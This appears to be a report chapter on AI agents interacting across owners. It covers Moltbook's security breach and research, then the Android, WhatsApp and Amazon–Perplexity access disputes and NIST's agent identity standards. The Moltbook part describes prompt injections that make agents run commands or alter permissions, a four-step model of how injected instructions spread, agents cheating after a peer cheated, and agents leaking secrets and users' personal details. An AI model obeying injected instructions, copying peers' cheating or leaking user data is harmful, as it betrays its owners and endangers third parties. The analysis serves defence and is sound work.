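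## Moltbook: agents of many owners on one open platform

The agents that attacked Hugging Face all belonged to OpenAI. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened on 28 January 2026, agents with thousands of different owners read and answer one another's posts. Within days, screenshots of agents founding a religion and plotting against humanity had spread around the world. People were behind much of this, but the site is a large public record of how agents with different owners interact.

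### How agents take part

Moltbook works like the discussion site Reddit. Agents post in topic communities called "submolts", comment, and vote on what others write. People may watch but aren't supposed to post.

Most of the agents run on OpenClaw, a free, open-source program that turns a language model into a personal assistant that its owner instructs through a messaging app. Peter Steinberger, an Austrian programmer, first released it in November 2025 under another name. The owner describes the agent's personality in a file called SOUL.md. On a schedule, typically every four hours or more, the agent reads Moltbook and decides whether to write something. OpenClaw users call this the heartbeat.

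*OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026) points out that these agents also do other work. An agent that reads a stranger's post may later handle its owner's email.

Moltbook is close to what Reid and colleagues call an open setting. Its operator can delete posts and accounts but has no control over an agent's model, permissions or actions elsewhere.

### Many accounts, few owners

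By the end of January, Moltbook claimed 1.5 million registered agents. Wiz, a security company that saw the site's database, reports in *Hacking Moltbook* that about 17,000 people owned them, an average of 88 each. Anyone could register millions more with a simple program, because the site didn't limit how fast agents could be registered.

The number of active agents is a better guide to Moltbook's size than the number registered. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (Garcia et al., 2026) counted about 185,000 active agents, which wrote over 4 million posts and 19 million comments. Moltbook claimed roughly 2.8 million registered agents when Meta bought it in March, according to TechRadar's *Everything you need to know about Moltbook, the 'Reddit for OpenClaw agents'*. Its creator, Matt Schlicht, and co-founder, Ben Parr, joined Meta's AI research division.

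### The exposed database

Schlicht has said that he wrote none of Moltbook's code and had his AI assistant build it. Wiz's researchers browsed the site as ordinary visitors and within minutes found a key that gave them full access to the database because one protective setting was missing. The database held 1.5 million login tokens, 35,000 email addresses and private messages between agents, some of which contained keys to OpenAI accounts.

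Anyone with an agent's token could post as that agent. The researchers could also rewrite existing posts, and changed one to prove it. They contacted Schlicht on the evening of 31 January, and he closed the last gap about three hours later. For over an hour after the first fix, outsiders could still edit any post, including those that thousands of agents were reading.

Fortune (2026) quotes Gal Nagli of Wiz as saying that there was no way to verify whether an agent or a person had written a post. Moltbook has since added a puzzle meant to keep people out, but a person can have an AI solve it.

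### Telling agents from their owners

In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Ning Li (2026) tried to use timing to distinguish posts that agents made on their own from posts their owners prompted. An agent that follows its heartbeat should post at fairly regular intervals, whereas an owner may prompt it at any moment. Li measured regularity by dividing the standard deviation of the gaps between an account's posts by the average gap. Gaps of 4, 4, 5 and 3 hours give about 0.2, while two gaps of half an hour followed by one of 47 hours give well above 1.

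Of 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15.3% scored below 0.5, which suggests an agent acting alone, and 54.8% scored above 1, which suggests human prompting. The other 29.9% were unclear.

After the security breach, Moltbook went offline for 44 hours, and owners had to reconnect their agents by hand. Accounts with irregular timing made up 87.7% of those that posted in the first six hours after it came back, as one would expect if people were prompting them. The paper compares this with 36.9% overall, which seems inconsistent with its own figure of 54.8%. Promotional wording and details of the owners' accounts, which might also reveal human involvement, were not significantly related to timing.

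The method can also overstate or understate human involvement. An agent on a laptop that sleeps at night will post irregularly and look human-directed even if nobody prompts it, while an agent that publishes its owner's advertisements on schedule will look autonomous. The 54.8% is therefore a rough sign of human involvement, not the share of posts that people wrote.

The conclusion about the famous posts has better support. Ning Li traced six viral themes to the accounts that first posted them and found that none had clearly begun with an autonomous agent. Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, found that several viral screenshots either came from human marketing accounts or showed posts that didn't exist.

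An owner can also shape an agent's unprompted posts through its SOUL.md file. Research cited in *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) found that agents' behaviour depended mainly on this file and much less on how others responded.

### Did the agents influence one another?

Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, studied 290,251 posts and about 1.84 million comments from the site's launch to 8 February. They converted each post into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, so that posts on similar subjects have similar numbers. They then ran several tests:

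- **Votes:** They took ten posts by an agent and compared the three most popular and the three least popular with the agent's next ten. The agents moved no closer to what had been popular than they appeared to when the researchers shuffled the scores.
- **Comments:** They compared the 20 posts an agent wrote before commenting on another agent's post with the 20 it wrote afterwards. On average, commenting had no effect on what the agent wrote about.
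- **Shared reputations:** They published 45 posts asking which accounts or posts were influential. Only 15 received comments, and only one of those received valid recommendations, which disagreed with one another.

The last test mostly shows that agents ignored the questions, so the other two are stronger evidence that they talked past each other, at least in the first 12 days. Ning Li similarly found that 93.8% of comments replied directly to a post rather than to another comment, and that agents rarely returned one another's attention.

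*MoltNet* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reached nearly the opposite conclusion. The researchers followed 148,000 agents for a month and reported that agents responded strongly to social rewards, adopted the norms of particular communities and enforced them. Both studies could be right, because an agent may pick up a community's style or format while still writing about the same subjects. Norms may also take longer than 12 days to form.

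Neither study settles whether agents would follow harmful instructions in a post. If an agent followed an instruction to send a stranger a file, then went back to writing about its usual subjects, the tests by Li, Li and Zhou would detect no influence.

Laboratory experiments are more useful here because researchers can control what each agent reads. *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?* (2026) put agents in teams and randomly varied one peer's message. A peer that admitted to cheating made the others cheat more, but one that reported the problem honestly had a larger effect in the other direction. Among DeepSeek agents that cheated, 35.6% claimed that cheating was normal when a peer had said it was, compared with 2.1% otherwise. GPT and Kimi agents had usually written the cheating answer into their code before the peer spoke, so the message came too late to change it.

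Agents can also copy one another's oversharing. *Got a Secret?* (2026) describes agents that volunteered details about their users' families and personal histories after others had disclosed something. It concludes that reading a community's posts is enough to affect an agent, even if the agent doesn't adopt the community's norms.

### How common harmful posts were

*When Agents Talk* (2026) classified 228,684 posts and found over 3,000 malicious ones, or about 1.3%. These included financial scams, phishing and prompt injections. Some injections were designed to make agents vote for or repost something, others to change an agent's settings or permissions, and others to run commands on its owner's computer. An earlier study by the Simula Research Laboratory, cited by Ning Li, found prompt injections in 2.6% of the content it examined.

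These figures count what accounts posted, not how many agents obeyed. They may also miss the more effective attacks. According to earlier work cited in *Got a Secret?*, ordinary persuasion worked far better on Moltbook than prompt injection. In *The Moltbook Files*, Brach, Beltoft and colleagues (2026) found that agents also leaked secrets in public, including passwords, access keys and cryptocurrency wallet recovery phrases in posts and comments from the first 12 days. They still lean towards calling the site a "harmless slopocalypse", a flood of worthless text.

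### How an instruction spreads

A language model receives its owner's instructions and the posts it reads as text, and it can't always tell which text it should obey. A harmful instruction can therefore spread in four steps:

1. An agent wakes up and reads a post that contains the instruction.
2. Its model mistakes the instruction for a legitimate command.
3. The agent carries it out with whatever permissions its owner has granted.
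4. If the instruction also asks for the message to be repeated, the agent posts it where others will read it.

Without the last step, the attacker has to reach every victim directly. The problem lasts longer if the agent saves the instruction in its memory or its SOUL.md file, because the agent may then follow the instruction again at every heartbeat.

Suppose each affected agent reaches k others, and a share p of them act on the message and pass it on. Each case then causes, on average,

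R = k × p

new cases. If k = 20 and p = 4%, R is 0.8. One case leads to 0.8 more, then 0.64, and so on, for a total of 1 ÷ (1 − 0.8) = 5 cases, including the original. The spread dies out.

If the number of links doubles to 40 and the agents are no more susceptible than before, R is 1.6. The tenth round alone brings 1.6¹⁰, or about 110, new cases on average. At one round every four hours, ten rounds take less than two days. If the 40 readers respond independently, about 35% of outbreaks that begin with a single agent die out, but an attacker can try again.

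The tipping point is p = 1 ÷ k, which is 5% for 20 links and 2.5% for 40, so a better-connected network needs more resistant agents to stay equally safe.

### What the model leaves out

Real agents have very unequal reach. At p = 4%, one affected agent whose posts reach 10,000 others causes 400 new cases, even if the average reach is only 20. But many of an agent's readers may have already seen the message, which slows the spread.

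The model also assumes that agents respond independently. Agents that share a language model may all obey the same message (a correlated failure), so an average compliance rate of 4% could mean that agents using one language model nearly always obey and the rest never do. If the agents that obey gather in the same communities, the message will spread further there than the average suggests.

On Moltbook, k depends mainly on which new posts the site shows. Ning Li found that autonomous agents made 85.9% of their first contacts through new posts, and that the character of a conversation faded quickly as agents replied to one another, so long reply chains are an unlikely route.

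p could be almost anything. In Magentic Marketplace, some models were almost immune to planted text, while others were easily controlled by it. In the Hugging Face incident, nearly all the established members of the message board joined the attack, but they were mostly copies of one model with similar aims. Agents with different owners would probably be harder to recruit.

Moltbook itself shows some signs of copying. About a third of messages in one early study were duplicates of viral templates, but an owner with 88 accounts can produce duplicates without any agent influencing another. Li, Li and Zhou also saw thousands of posts that created cryptocurrency tokens, and concluded that agents can coordinate quickly when there is a direct incentive. These findings are not enough to estimate R, which would require knowing how often agents that read a harmful instruction both obeyed it and passed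 it on.

### Defences and what they cost

An owner can limit the damage to themselves by using a separate agent for Moltbook, with no access to email, payments or saved passwords, and by preventing it from editing its own SOUL.md file. This does little to stop harmful messages from spreading, because an agent can pass them on as long as it is allowed to post. Requiring the owner's approval for each post would stop the spread if the owner read the posts carefully. But an agent that needs approval for everything saves little time, and an agent that can't act on what it reads can't use good tips from other agents.

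Owners also have too little reason to take such precautions, because careful owners bear all the inconvenience but get only part of the benefit. If half of all owners stopped their agents from passing on instructions, R would fall from 1.6 to 0.8 and the outbreak would die out, which would protect the other half as well.

The platform can reduce k by limiting how often accounts post, and can filter posts before agents read them. Moltbook has shown that it can act against abuse. Four accounts that Ning Li identified as a coordinated bot farm wrote 32.1% of all comments before the platform intervened, and 0.5% afterwards. (Identity checks would make such fleets harder to run.)

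Because most posts are harmless, even an accurate filter can block many of them by mistake. A filter that catches 90% of harmful posts and wrongly blocks 1% of the rest would cut R from 1.6 to 0.16, but on the posts in *When Agents Talk* it would block about 2,260 harmless posts along with 2,700 harmful ones. Posts that warn other agents about an attack would be among the most likely to be wrongly blocked, since they describe the attack. Losing those warnings would matter if honest peers influence agents as strongly as they did in *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?*. Telling agents that their chat is monitored looks less promising, since it increased prohibited discussion in the same experiment.

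The model's developer can lower p for many owners at once by training the model to ignore commands in text it was only asked to read. If the training goes too far, the agent will also ignore instructions its owner wanted it to follow, such as the steps in a manual. Developers should also be careful about training on Moltbook posts. When Brach and colleagues trained a model on them, its truthfulness score fell from 0.366 to 0.187.

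A developer's fix protects only the agents that use the new version. OpenClaw lets owners choose which model their agent uses, and some may keep an older open-weight model that its developer can't update.

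## Disputes over access: Android, WhatsApp and Amazon against Perplexity

Moltbook's operator wanted agents on its site, but other platforms try to keep agents out or favour their own. Google reserves parts of its Android phone software for its own assistant, Gemini. Meta removed competing chatbots from WhatsApp, and Amazon sued Perplexity, an AI search company, over an assistant that shops on Amazon for its users. By early November 2026, regulators or judges had ruled against the platform in all three disputes, but none was over.

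### Android functions reserved for Gemini

Suppose the traveller has an Android phone but prefers another company's assistant to Gemini. She can install it and chat with it, but she can't wake it by voice while the screen is off or have it check her in through her airline's app in the background, because Android reserves these functions almost entirely for Google's own services.

The European Union's Digital Markets Act (DMA) sets rules for "gatekeepers", large platforms that other businesses rely on to reach consumers. Article 6(7) requires a gatekeeper that controls an operating system to give other companies free and effective access to the features its own services use. About 60% of mobile users in Europe have Android devices, so this duty matters to companies that sell AI assistants there.

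The European Commission, which enforces the DMA, decided in July 2026 what the duty means for AI assistants. As the European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings* explains, Google (whose parent company is Alphabet) must open 11 functions:

| Function | What another company's assistant will be able to do | May Google require certification? |
|---|---|---|
| Long press on the home button | Open on top of whatever the user is doing | No |
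| Always-on wake word | Respond to its own spoken name, even with the display off | No |
| Central access to app data | Search data on the phone that the user and app developers have chosen to share | Yes |
| Context-aware intelligence | Make suggestions unprompted, based on the user's location or screen | Yes |
| Ambient data | Use live input from the microphone, camera and screen | No |
| Structured integration with apps | Carry out tasks that developers have chosen to offer, such as "send a message" | Yes |
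| Screen automation | Operate an app in a separate window by imitating a user | Yes |
| System integration | Change settings such as brightness or Bluetooth | Yes |
| System-level on-device models | Use AI models that are already on the phone | No |
| On-device model implementation | Install and run its own models on the same terms as Google's | No |
| Background execution | Keep working while the user does something else | No |

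Google must provide all this for free, on Android phones from every manufacturer, by 1 August 2027. It has another year to let several assistants listen for their own wake words at once. If Google improves any of the 11 functions for Gemini, it must give competitors the improvement at the same time.

Structured integration works much like MCP, in that an app's developer lists the tasks it offers and the assistant calls one. With screen automation, the assistant operates the app through the buttons meant for people. The Commission requires the user's consent for this but doesn't mention the developer's, so assistants may still be able to use an airline's app even if the airline offers them no tasks.

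### Certification and other safeguards

Users decide which assistants may use which functions. For five of the functions, Google may also require assistants to meet conditions on privacy, security and integrity. These must be objective and non-discriminatory, and Google can't add commercial ones. It must publish a draft of the conditions by 1 February 2027 and the final version by 1 May. Every applicant must get a decision within four weeks, so a company that applies on the first day should know the result about two months before the August deadline.

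According to Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the Gate* (2026), a legal commentary, an applicant for certification may have to show that its assistant is "adequately hardened against key agentic risks" and that it keeps up with new vulnerabilities. Independent bodies can issue certificates too, but Google approves these bodies, can revoke certificates and chooses who hears appeals. Google can also temporarily suspend a certified assistant if it has consistent evidence of practices that could cause immediate harm to users.

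Article 6(7) allows a gatekeeper to take "strictly necessary and proportionate measures" to protect the integrity of the operating system, provided it justifies them. EU data protection and product security laws still apply.

### Security and competition on Android

Google has a serious security argument. Android normally runs each app in a sandbox, which keeps it away from other apps' data. An assistant that reads the screen and operates other apps has to reach outside its sandbox. If an email contains a prompt injection, an ordinary mail app only displays it, but an assistant might follow the injected instructions and open the user's banking app. Kleidermacher and Liderman (2026) add in *Balancing Interoperability and Security in the Age of AI* that scammers regularly talk people into granting access. Asking for consent therefore does little to protect someone who already trusts the scammer.

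Kleidermacher and Liderman, who both work on Android security at Google, object that any app could get continuous access to the microphone, camera and screen without certification. They also say that users could bypass certification, even for screen automation, and that independent bodies could certify assistants without Google's oversight. The complaint about oversight seems overstated if Google approves those bodies and can revoke their certificates, as Wolters Kluwer reports.

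Twelve outside security experts signed the post, though several work for testing and certification companies, which could gain business from stricter checks. Apple (2026) raised similar objections to the Commission's draft, including the risk that voice-activated assistants would record people by accident. The same article requires Apple to open its iPhone software, so Apple would benefit if the duty were read narrowly.

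According to Google's *The DMA should not undercut security & privacy for Europeans*, assistants can already get deeper access safely, because phone makers vet them. But this requires a deal with a phone maker, which a small developer may struggle to get.

The first argument for mandated access is lock-in. An assistant has to be easy to call up, have access to what the user is looking at, be able to act and have enough computing power. If any of these is weak, users may go back to Gemini, however good the competitor's model is. If Gemini also builds up a record of the traveller's habits, switching will become harder for her each month.

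Supporters can also point out that Gemini reads the same emails as its competitors, and that being made by Google doesn't make it immune to prompt injection. Google's best reply is that it sees attacks across all of Android and is accountable to users for the safety of their phones.

The Commission partly accepted the security argument. Its April draft had no certification scheme, but the July decision added one. A Wolters Kluwer commentary calls this a step backwards, because the five restricted functions are nearly the same as those most valuable to a competing assistant. It also describes the scheme as inconsistent with an earlier decision on Apple, in which the Commission held that a gatekeeper can't choose which companies benefit from the duty. A regulator would have difficulty checking a condition such as "adequately hardened" from outside.

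Certification seems justified for a function like screen automation, where a hijacked assistant could spend money or delete files. Google's control over certification is harder to defend because it lets Google judge its competitors. In aviation, regulators oversee collision-avoidance equipment rather than leaving that to competing manufacturers. An independent certifier could do the same for screen automation, using Google's data on attacks.

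On 29 September, Google appealed to the EU's General Court against this decision and another that requires it to share search data. Hindustan Times' *Google Appeals EU Requests on Android AI Access, Search Data Sharing* quotes its claim that the decisions "weaken vital security protections on Android". CNA's *Google asks EU court to suspend order* reported that Google also asked the court to suspend the search data order during the case. Google apparently did not ask it to suspend the Android order. The law firm Macfarlanes' *The Price Of Being A Gatekeeper* (2026) found no ruling on the suspension request by 2 November. The Android decision therefore remains binding, and Google must keep preparing for August 2027 even though it may win its appeal.

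### WhatsApp: a ban, then a fee

Until January 2026, people could message ChatGPT, Perplexity and smaller assistants such as Luzia and Poke from inside WhatsApp, according to The Brussels Times' *EU accuses Meta of stifling competition*. These assistants used the WhatsApp Business API, an interface that lets a company's software send and receive messages. This access is much narrower than what the Android functions provide, because the assistant can answer people's messages but can't operate their phones.

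In October 2025, Meta changed WhatsApp's terms to exclude other companies' general-purpose assistants from 15 January 2026, leaving Meta AI as the only one on the service. The Commission opened an investigation in December under general competition law, which forbids companies from abusing a dominant position. Unlike the DMA, this law doesn't list in advance what a company must open to others. The Commission has to establish that Meta is dominant and that the exclusion is an abuse, which can take years.

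The European Commission can order interim measures before a final decision if the conduct appears at first sight to break the rules and could do serious and irreparable harm in the meantime. In February, the Commission argued in *Commission notifies Meta of possible interim measures* (2026) that Meta's ban could keep competitors from entering or expanding in a fast-growing market.

Meta let the assistants back in the following month, but for a fee. As the law firm Steptoe's *Must Meta Open WhatsApp to Competing AI Assistants* explains, the Commission took the preliminary view that the fee shut competitors out just as the ban had. It sent Meta further objections in April and extended the case to Italy, whose own competition authority had acted earlier. In June, the European Commission (2026) imposed interim measures. Meta must restore free access until the investigation ends, according to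 European Interest's *Commission implements interim measures to ensure free access to WhatsApp*.

Meta rejected the Commission's case, and there is a reasonable argument for its side. Anyone who wants ChatGPT can quickly install the app, and a popular chatbot may send far more messages than a shop that confirms deliveries. Meta also built the network and pays to run it, so arguably it should not have to carry a competitor's traffic for free.

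Whether a fee works like a ban depends partly on its size. Suppose an assistant's provider earns 2 cents from a conversation of ten messages. If Meta charges 1 cent a message, the provider pays 10 cents and loses 8, so the fee works like a ban. If Meta charges only what each message costs it, say 0.1 cents, the provider pays 1 cent and has 1 cent left for its other costs.

Supporters of access would add that a separate app isn't a full substitute. People who already have WhatsApp open will tend to use the assistant in it, and a new company may never persuade them to install another app. By the time a long investigation ends, Meta AI could have won most of these users. This is a good reason for a temporary order granting free access, which is easier to enforce than a fair price. Free access would be harder to justify as a permanent rule, because a fee that only covered Meta's costs could also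 keep the market open.

The Commission hasn't yet found that Meta broke the law. Its investigation was still under way in November, according to Macfarlanes.

### Amazon and Perplexity's assistant

The assistant in Perplexity's web browser, Comet, can act inside a customer's password-protected Amazon account. When the customer asks for an item, the assistant takes screenshots and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the site. This description comes from the appeal ruling, quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *9th Circuit reverses injunction* (2026). The assistant doesn't need a special interface from Amazon, because it uses the same pages as a person.

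Before Perplexity released Comet, Amazon told the company that its AI products couldn't use the Amazon store. According to the law firm Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), Perplexity declined to use a "user-agent string" (a label that software sends to a website) that would have let Amazon recognise and block the assistant. Amazon sued in November 2025.

Amazon's case relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, and a similar Californian law. According to Engadget's *Perplexity has successfully overturned Amazon's injunction on its AI shopping bot*, Amazon had to show that Perplexity intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation, obtained information from it, and thereby caused losses of at least $5,000 within a year.

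In March 2026, a district court sided with Amazon. The judge found that Amazon was likely to win because it hadn't authorised Perplexity's access, whether or not its customers had, according to the law firm Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026). The judge issued a preliminary injunction, an order that applies until the case is decided. It barred Perplexity from using AI agents in Amazon's protected systems and told it to destroy the data it had obtained there, as eWeek's *Amazon Wins Injunction Against Perplexity Over Comet Browser Access* reported. About a week later, the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, paused the injunction.

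On 4 August, the Ninth Circuit set the injunction aside. It held that the customer accesses Amazon's computers, using the assistant as a tool, and that Perplexity itself probably doesn't access them. If so, Perplexity doesn't need Amazon's authorisation under these laws. Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) notes that no other federal appeals court had ruled on how the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act applies to AI agents.

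Amazon could fairly object that the assistant is more than a tool. After a customer asks for a cheap lamp, Perplexity's software makes every other decision, including what to click and which lamp to show. Perplexity's servers also receive pictures of pages from the customer's private account, and Amazon has to trust the security of a company it never agreed to deal with. Amazon said that Perplexity had ignored repeated requests to stop, according to The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools*.

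Perplexity's case rests on the customer's right to choose her own software, since she is using her own account and money and could click the same buttons herself. Perplexity also questioned Amazon's motives, saying that AI agents "don't have eyeballs to see the pervasive advertising Amazon bombards its users with". *Amazon's Bot Ban Aims To Stifle AI Rivals, 9th Circ. Told* (Atkins, 2026) reports that Perplexity told the appeals court Amazon wanted to protect its own AI tools. Under Amazon's reading of the law, any website could make using an unwelcome browser feature a hacking offence by announcing a ban on it. The Knight First Amendment Institute and the American Civil Liberties Union urged the court to reject that broad reading, according to the institute's *Ninth Circuit Vacates Injunction Against Perplexity’s AI Agents*.

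The court also found that the possible harm to Amazon didn't justify the injunction, which "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology" (quoted in MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban*, 2026).

On 10 September, the Ninth Circuit left its ruling in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). The lawsuit can continue in the district court.

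Mealey's *9th Circuit Vacates Injunction In Amazon Suit Against Perplexity* (2026) reports that the judges noted limits to their holding. They were judging whether Amazon was likely to win under two computer-access laws, and they relied on the fact that the assistant can't act without the user's direction. An agent that logs in from its maker's servers every night, without a new request from the customer, might not get the same treatment. The ruling also doesn't require Amazon to cooperate with Perplexity, for example by reversing a site redesign that stops the assistant from working.

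### Why an agent might hide what it is

Platforms have good reasons to want to know when a visitor is an agent. A shop's fraud checks may look for unusual behaviour, and an assistant that moves through an account very quickly can look like a thief with a stolen password. Thieves become harder to spot as more legitimate agents pass for people. A shop that recognised an agent could also ask the customer to confirm a large order.

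But Amazon had already announced that it would refuse Perplexity's products, so Perplexity would probably have lost access if it had labelled its agent honestly. A platform that wants agents to identify themselves has to offer their developers something in return, and a company that competes with those agents may not want to. The Android decision makes such an exchange a legal requirement. A competing assistant must pass checks before it can use the restricted functions, and Google must admit it if it passes. Amazon and Perplexity have no such arrangement, so even a company with nothing else to hide has a reason to conceal its agent's identity. Better technology for identifying agents, which US standards bodies are working on, won't remove this incentive by itself.

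### Who pays when the agent makes a mistake

If the traveller asks her assistant for one non-refundable ticket at 80 euros and it buys seven, somebody loses 480 euros. Who pays depends on contracts and consumer law. The three disputes are about access and don't settle that question, but how the assistant got its access affects who is likely to bear the loss.

A platform with a duty to interoperate has to admit the assistant. If the assistant bought the tickets through the airline's Android app, the order came from the traveller's account and card, so she would probably bear the loss first. She could then try to recover it from the assistant's maker, if the maker's terms allow. It would be unfair to make Google pay for the mistakes of an assistant it had to let in. That is less clear if Google itself certified the assistant and missed an obvious fault.

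Under a voluntary standard such as A2A, each company can refuse to connect, so companies can settle who is liable for mistakes beforehand. The airline could accept orders only from assistants whose makers agree to cover their mistakes. If the airline and the assistant also used AP2, its signed mandates could show whether the traveller had authorised one ticket or seven. But companies with bargaining power can write terms that leave the loss with the customer, who has little say in them.

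When an assistant uses an airline's site without consent, the airline may not know that an agent was involved and will probably treat all seven tickets as the traveller's own purchase. If she disputes the payment and her bank takes her side, the airline loses the money and has no contract with the assistant's maker under which to recover it. A shop can therefore lose money because of faults in software that it refused to allow, which supports Amazon's position better than the hacking law does.

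The Ninth Circuit's reasoning could also work against customers. If the traveller is the one using the airline's site and the assistant is only her tool, the airline can argue that she bought the seven tickets. The court was interpreting a law on computer access, not deciding who is bound by a purchase, but companies may try to extend its reasoning to purchases.

In all these cases, the assistant's maker is usually best placed to prevent the mistake, since it can test the software and add a confirmation step before large orders. A platform could require the maker to carry insurance or promise to compensate users as a condition of access. On Android, though, Google may set conditions only on privacy, security and integrity, so it probably couldn't require either. Legislators who force a platform to admit other companies' agents would have to impose such requirements themselves.

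## The NIST initiative: standards for agent identity, authority and records

Suppose an AI assistant buys a traveller seven tickets she didn't want. To decide who should pay, someone must first find out which agent ordered them, for whom and with what permission. If the assistant logged in with the traveller's password, the airline's records show only that she bought them herself. The US government's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has worked on this problem since early 2026 as part of a wider programme on AI agents.

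### Three pillars and two consultations

NIST launched the AI Agent Standards Initiative on 17 February 2026 through its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* gives the risk of fragmentation as the reason. If people can't rely on agents, or agents can't work with other systems, fewer will adopt them. NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) divides the work into three pillars:

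- industry standards, for which NIST holds technical meetings, looks for gaps and writes voluntary guidelines
- open protocols, where NIST tries to reduce barriers to interoperability and the National Science Foundation funds open-source projects
- research on agent identity, along with security tests that should help protocol designers and let consumers compare products.

CAISI took public comments on agent security until 9 March. A separate consultation on identity ran until 2 April. It was based on *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a paper from NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), which builds example security systems from commercial products. In the paper, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) asked how a company should identify an agent, check that it is genuine, limit what it may do and record what it did.

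About 650 people and organisations replied by email, most with dozens of pages of attachments, according to Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents*. NIST has since published a summary of the replies and two posts on agent identity, in August and October. In September, NIST (2026) also finalised more general guidelines on protecting tokens, the digital passes that software shows to get access. (A September executive order requires federal agencies to call AI "super intelligence". CAISI is now CAISSI, and in October it co-published voluntary practices for handling incidents, as National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* reports.)

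NIST's guidelines for agents are voluntary, so NIST can't fine an airline that ignores them or shut its agent out of a network. The guidelines could still become binding if large customers or insurers wrote them into contracts.

The initiative also aims at "cementing U.S. dominance at the technological frontier". This aim may help it win support in Washington, but it's awkward for a programme on interoperability, because the standards can work worldwide only if agents from other countries use them too.

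### Why passwords and ordinary accounts fail

The easiest way to let an assistant use an airline account is to give it the password. NIST's August post, *Back to the Future*, by Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo, describes this practice as common among individuals and employees.

If a traveller gives an AI assistant her airline password, the airline can't tell the assistant's actions from hers, so neither of them can prove whether she ordered something herself. The password also opens the whole account, although the assistant may need only to book one flight. And if three assistants share the password and she wants to stop one, she has to change it and give the new one to the other two.

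Developers often use an API key instead, which is a long string of characters that a program sends with each request. This avoids sharing a person's password, but anyone who copies the key can use it, and it usually gives broad access. Fisher and Galluzzo note that developers leave keys unprotected in configuration files and logs. The exposed tokens at Moltbook and the login credentials that agents found before the attack on Hugging Face illustrate the risk of leaving credentials unprotected.

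Running the agent on the user's computer, under her account, has the same drawback as sharing a password. The agent can open every file she can, and the computer records its commands as hers.

Fisher and Galluzzo warn that asking her to approve every step can cause consent fatigue, in which people who see too many requests start to click "allow" without reading them. Attackers already exploit this by sending someone login requests until they approve one. A record of her approval then proves very little. She could instead approve a whole plan in advance, and the agent would have to ask her again only before departing from it.

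Fisher and Galluzzo conclude that each agent needs its own identifier, credentials and permissions, linked to the person or system that operates it. It's less clear what counts as one agent. Biometric Update's *Kantara finds human identity risk models fall short for AI agents* reports that the Kantara Initiative, a digital identity organisation, is concerned that people can copy agents in large numbers and that some agents exist for only seconds. If an assistant's maker runs a thousand copies and an attacker hijacks one, the airline needs to block that copy without blocking the others. Booth and colleagues asked whether an agent's identity should be permanent or last only for one task. It might be sensible to give the product a permanent identity and each copy a temporary one.

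### What each agent in a chain has to prove

Suppose the traveller asks her assistant for a refundable return flight to Lisbon for under 400 euros. The assistant instructs a travel company's agent, which finds a flight for 372 euros and instructs a payment company's agent to pay for it.

Security engineers separate identification (which agent is this?), authentication (can it prove that?) and authorisation (what may it do?). In this chain:

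1. The traveller signs in to an identity provider, a service that vouches for her to other companies, and approves the assistant's limits.
2. The assistant proves to the travel company that it is the agent she approved, and that she allowed it to hire another agent.
3. The travel agent proves to the payment company that it is the agent the assistant hired, and that its request falls within her limits.
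4. The payment agent proves to the card company that it may make this payment for this order.

Each agent should get only the part of the previous agent's authority that it needs, which security engineers call least privilege. For this booking, the limits might look like this:

| | Assistant | Travel agent | Payment agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Arrange one trip to Lisbon | Book one refundable return flight | Pay for one order |
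| Spending | Up to 400 euros | Up to 400 euros | 372 euros |
| Data | Calendar, passport details, card reference | Passport details, card reference | Card reference |
| Permission ends | At midnight | After an hour | After five minutes |

Much of the technology for this already exists. OAuth 2.0, a standard from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), lets a person give an app limited access to an account without sharing her password. Booth and colleagues note that MCP already uses OAuth as its main way to authorise agents. An agent can swap its token for another one to use further down the chain, under a related IETF standard from 2020 called OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange. The payment agent's token might contain the following, slightly simplified:

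```
{
  "sub": "traveller",
  "aud": "(the card company)",
  "exp": "(five minutes from now)",
  "act": {
    "sub": "payment-agent",
    "act": {
      "sub": "travel-agent",
      "act": { "sub": "travel-assistant" }
    }
  },
  "authorization_details": [{
    "type": "payment",
    "amount": "372.00",
    "currency": "EUR",
    "order": "4471"
  }],
  "cnf": { "jkt": "(fingerprint of the payment agent's key)" }
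}
```

The outer "sub" field identifies the person the agents act for, and "aud" identifies the only company that should accept the token. The "act" field lists the agents, with the current one first. The "authorization_details" field comes from an extension called Rich Authorization Requests and sets the exact limits, whereas an older token might have allowed "payments" in general. The "cnf" field ties the token to a secret key that the payment agent holds, so a thief who copies the token can't use it without the key.

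The list of agents has limited use because, under the 2020 standard, a company that receives the token must base its decision on the current agent and treat the earlier ones as information only. A card company that distrusted the travel agent could see the agent's name in the token but couldn't refuse the payment for that reason without breaking the standard. Transaction Tokens, a newer specification that Fisher and Galluzzo mention, is meant to carry information about the original permission along the whole chain and help ensure that authority shrinks at each step.

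### Where narrowing isn't enough

If every company enforces the limits it receives, the effective limit is the smallest one in the chain. If a travel agent received a limit of 400 euros and tried to pass on a limit of 500, the payment agent's limit would still be 400.

But an assistant can also divide work among several agents at once. Suppose it uses three travel-booking agents to save time and gives each a limit of 400 euros. No agent has more authority than the assistant, but together they could spend 1,200 euros. To prevent this, somebody has to keep a running total and check every payment against it. That is simple inside one company, but between companies it makes every payment depend on a central service.

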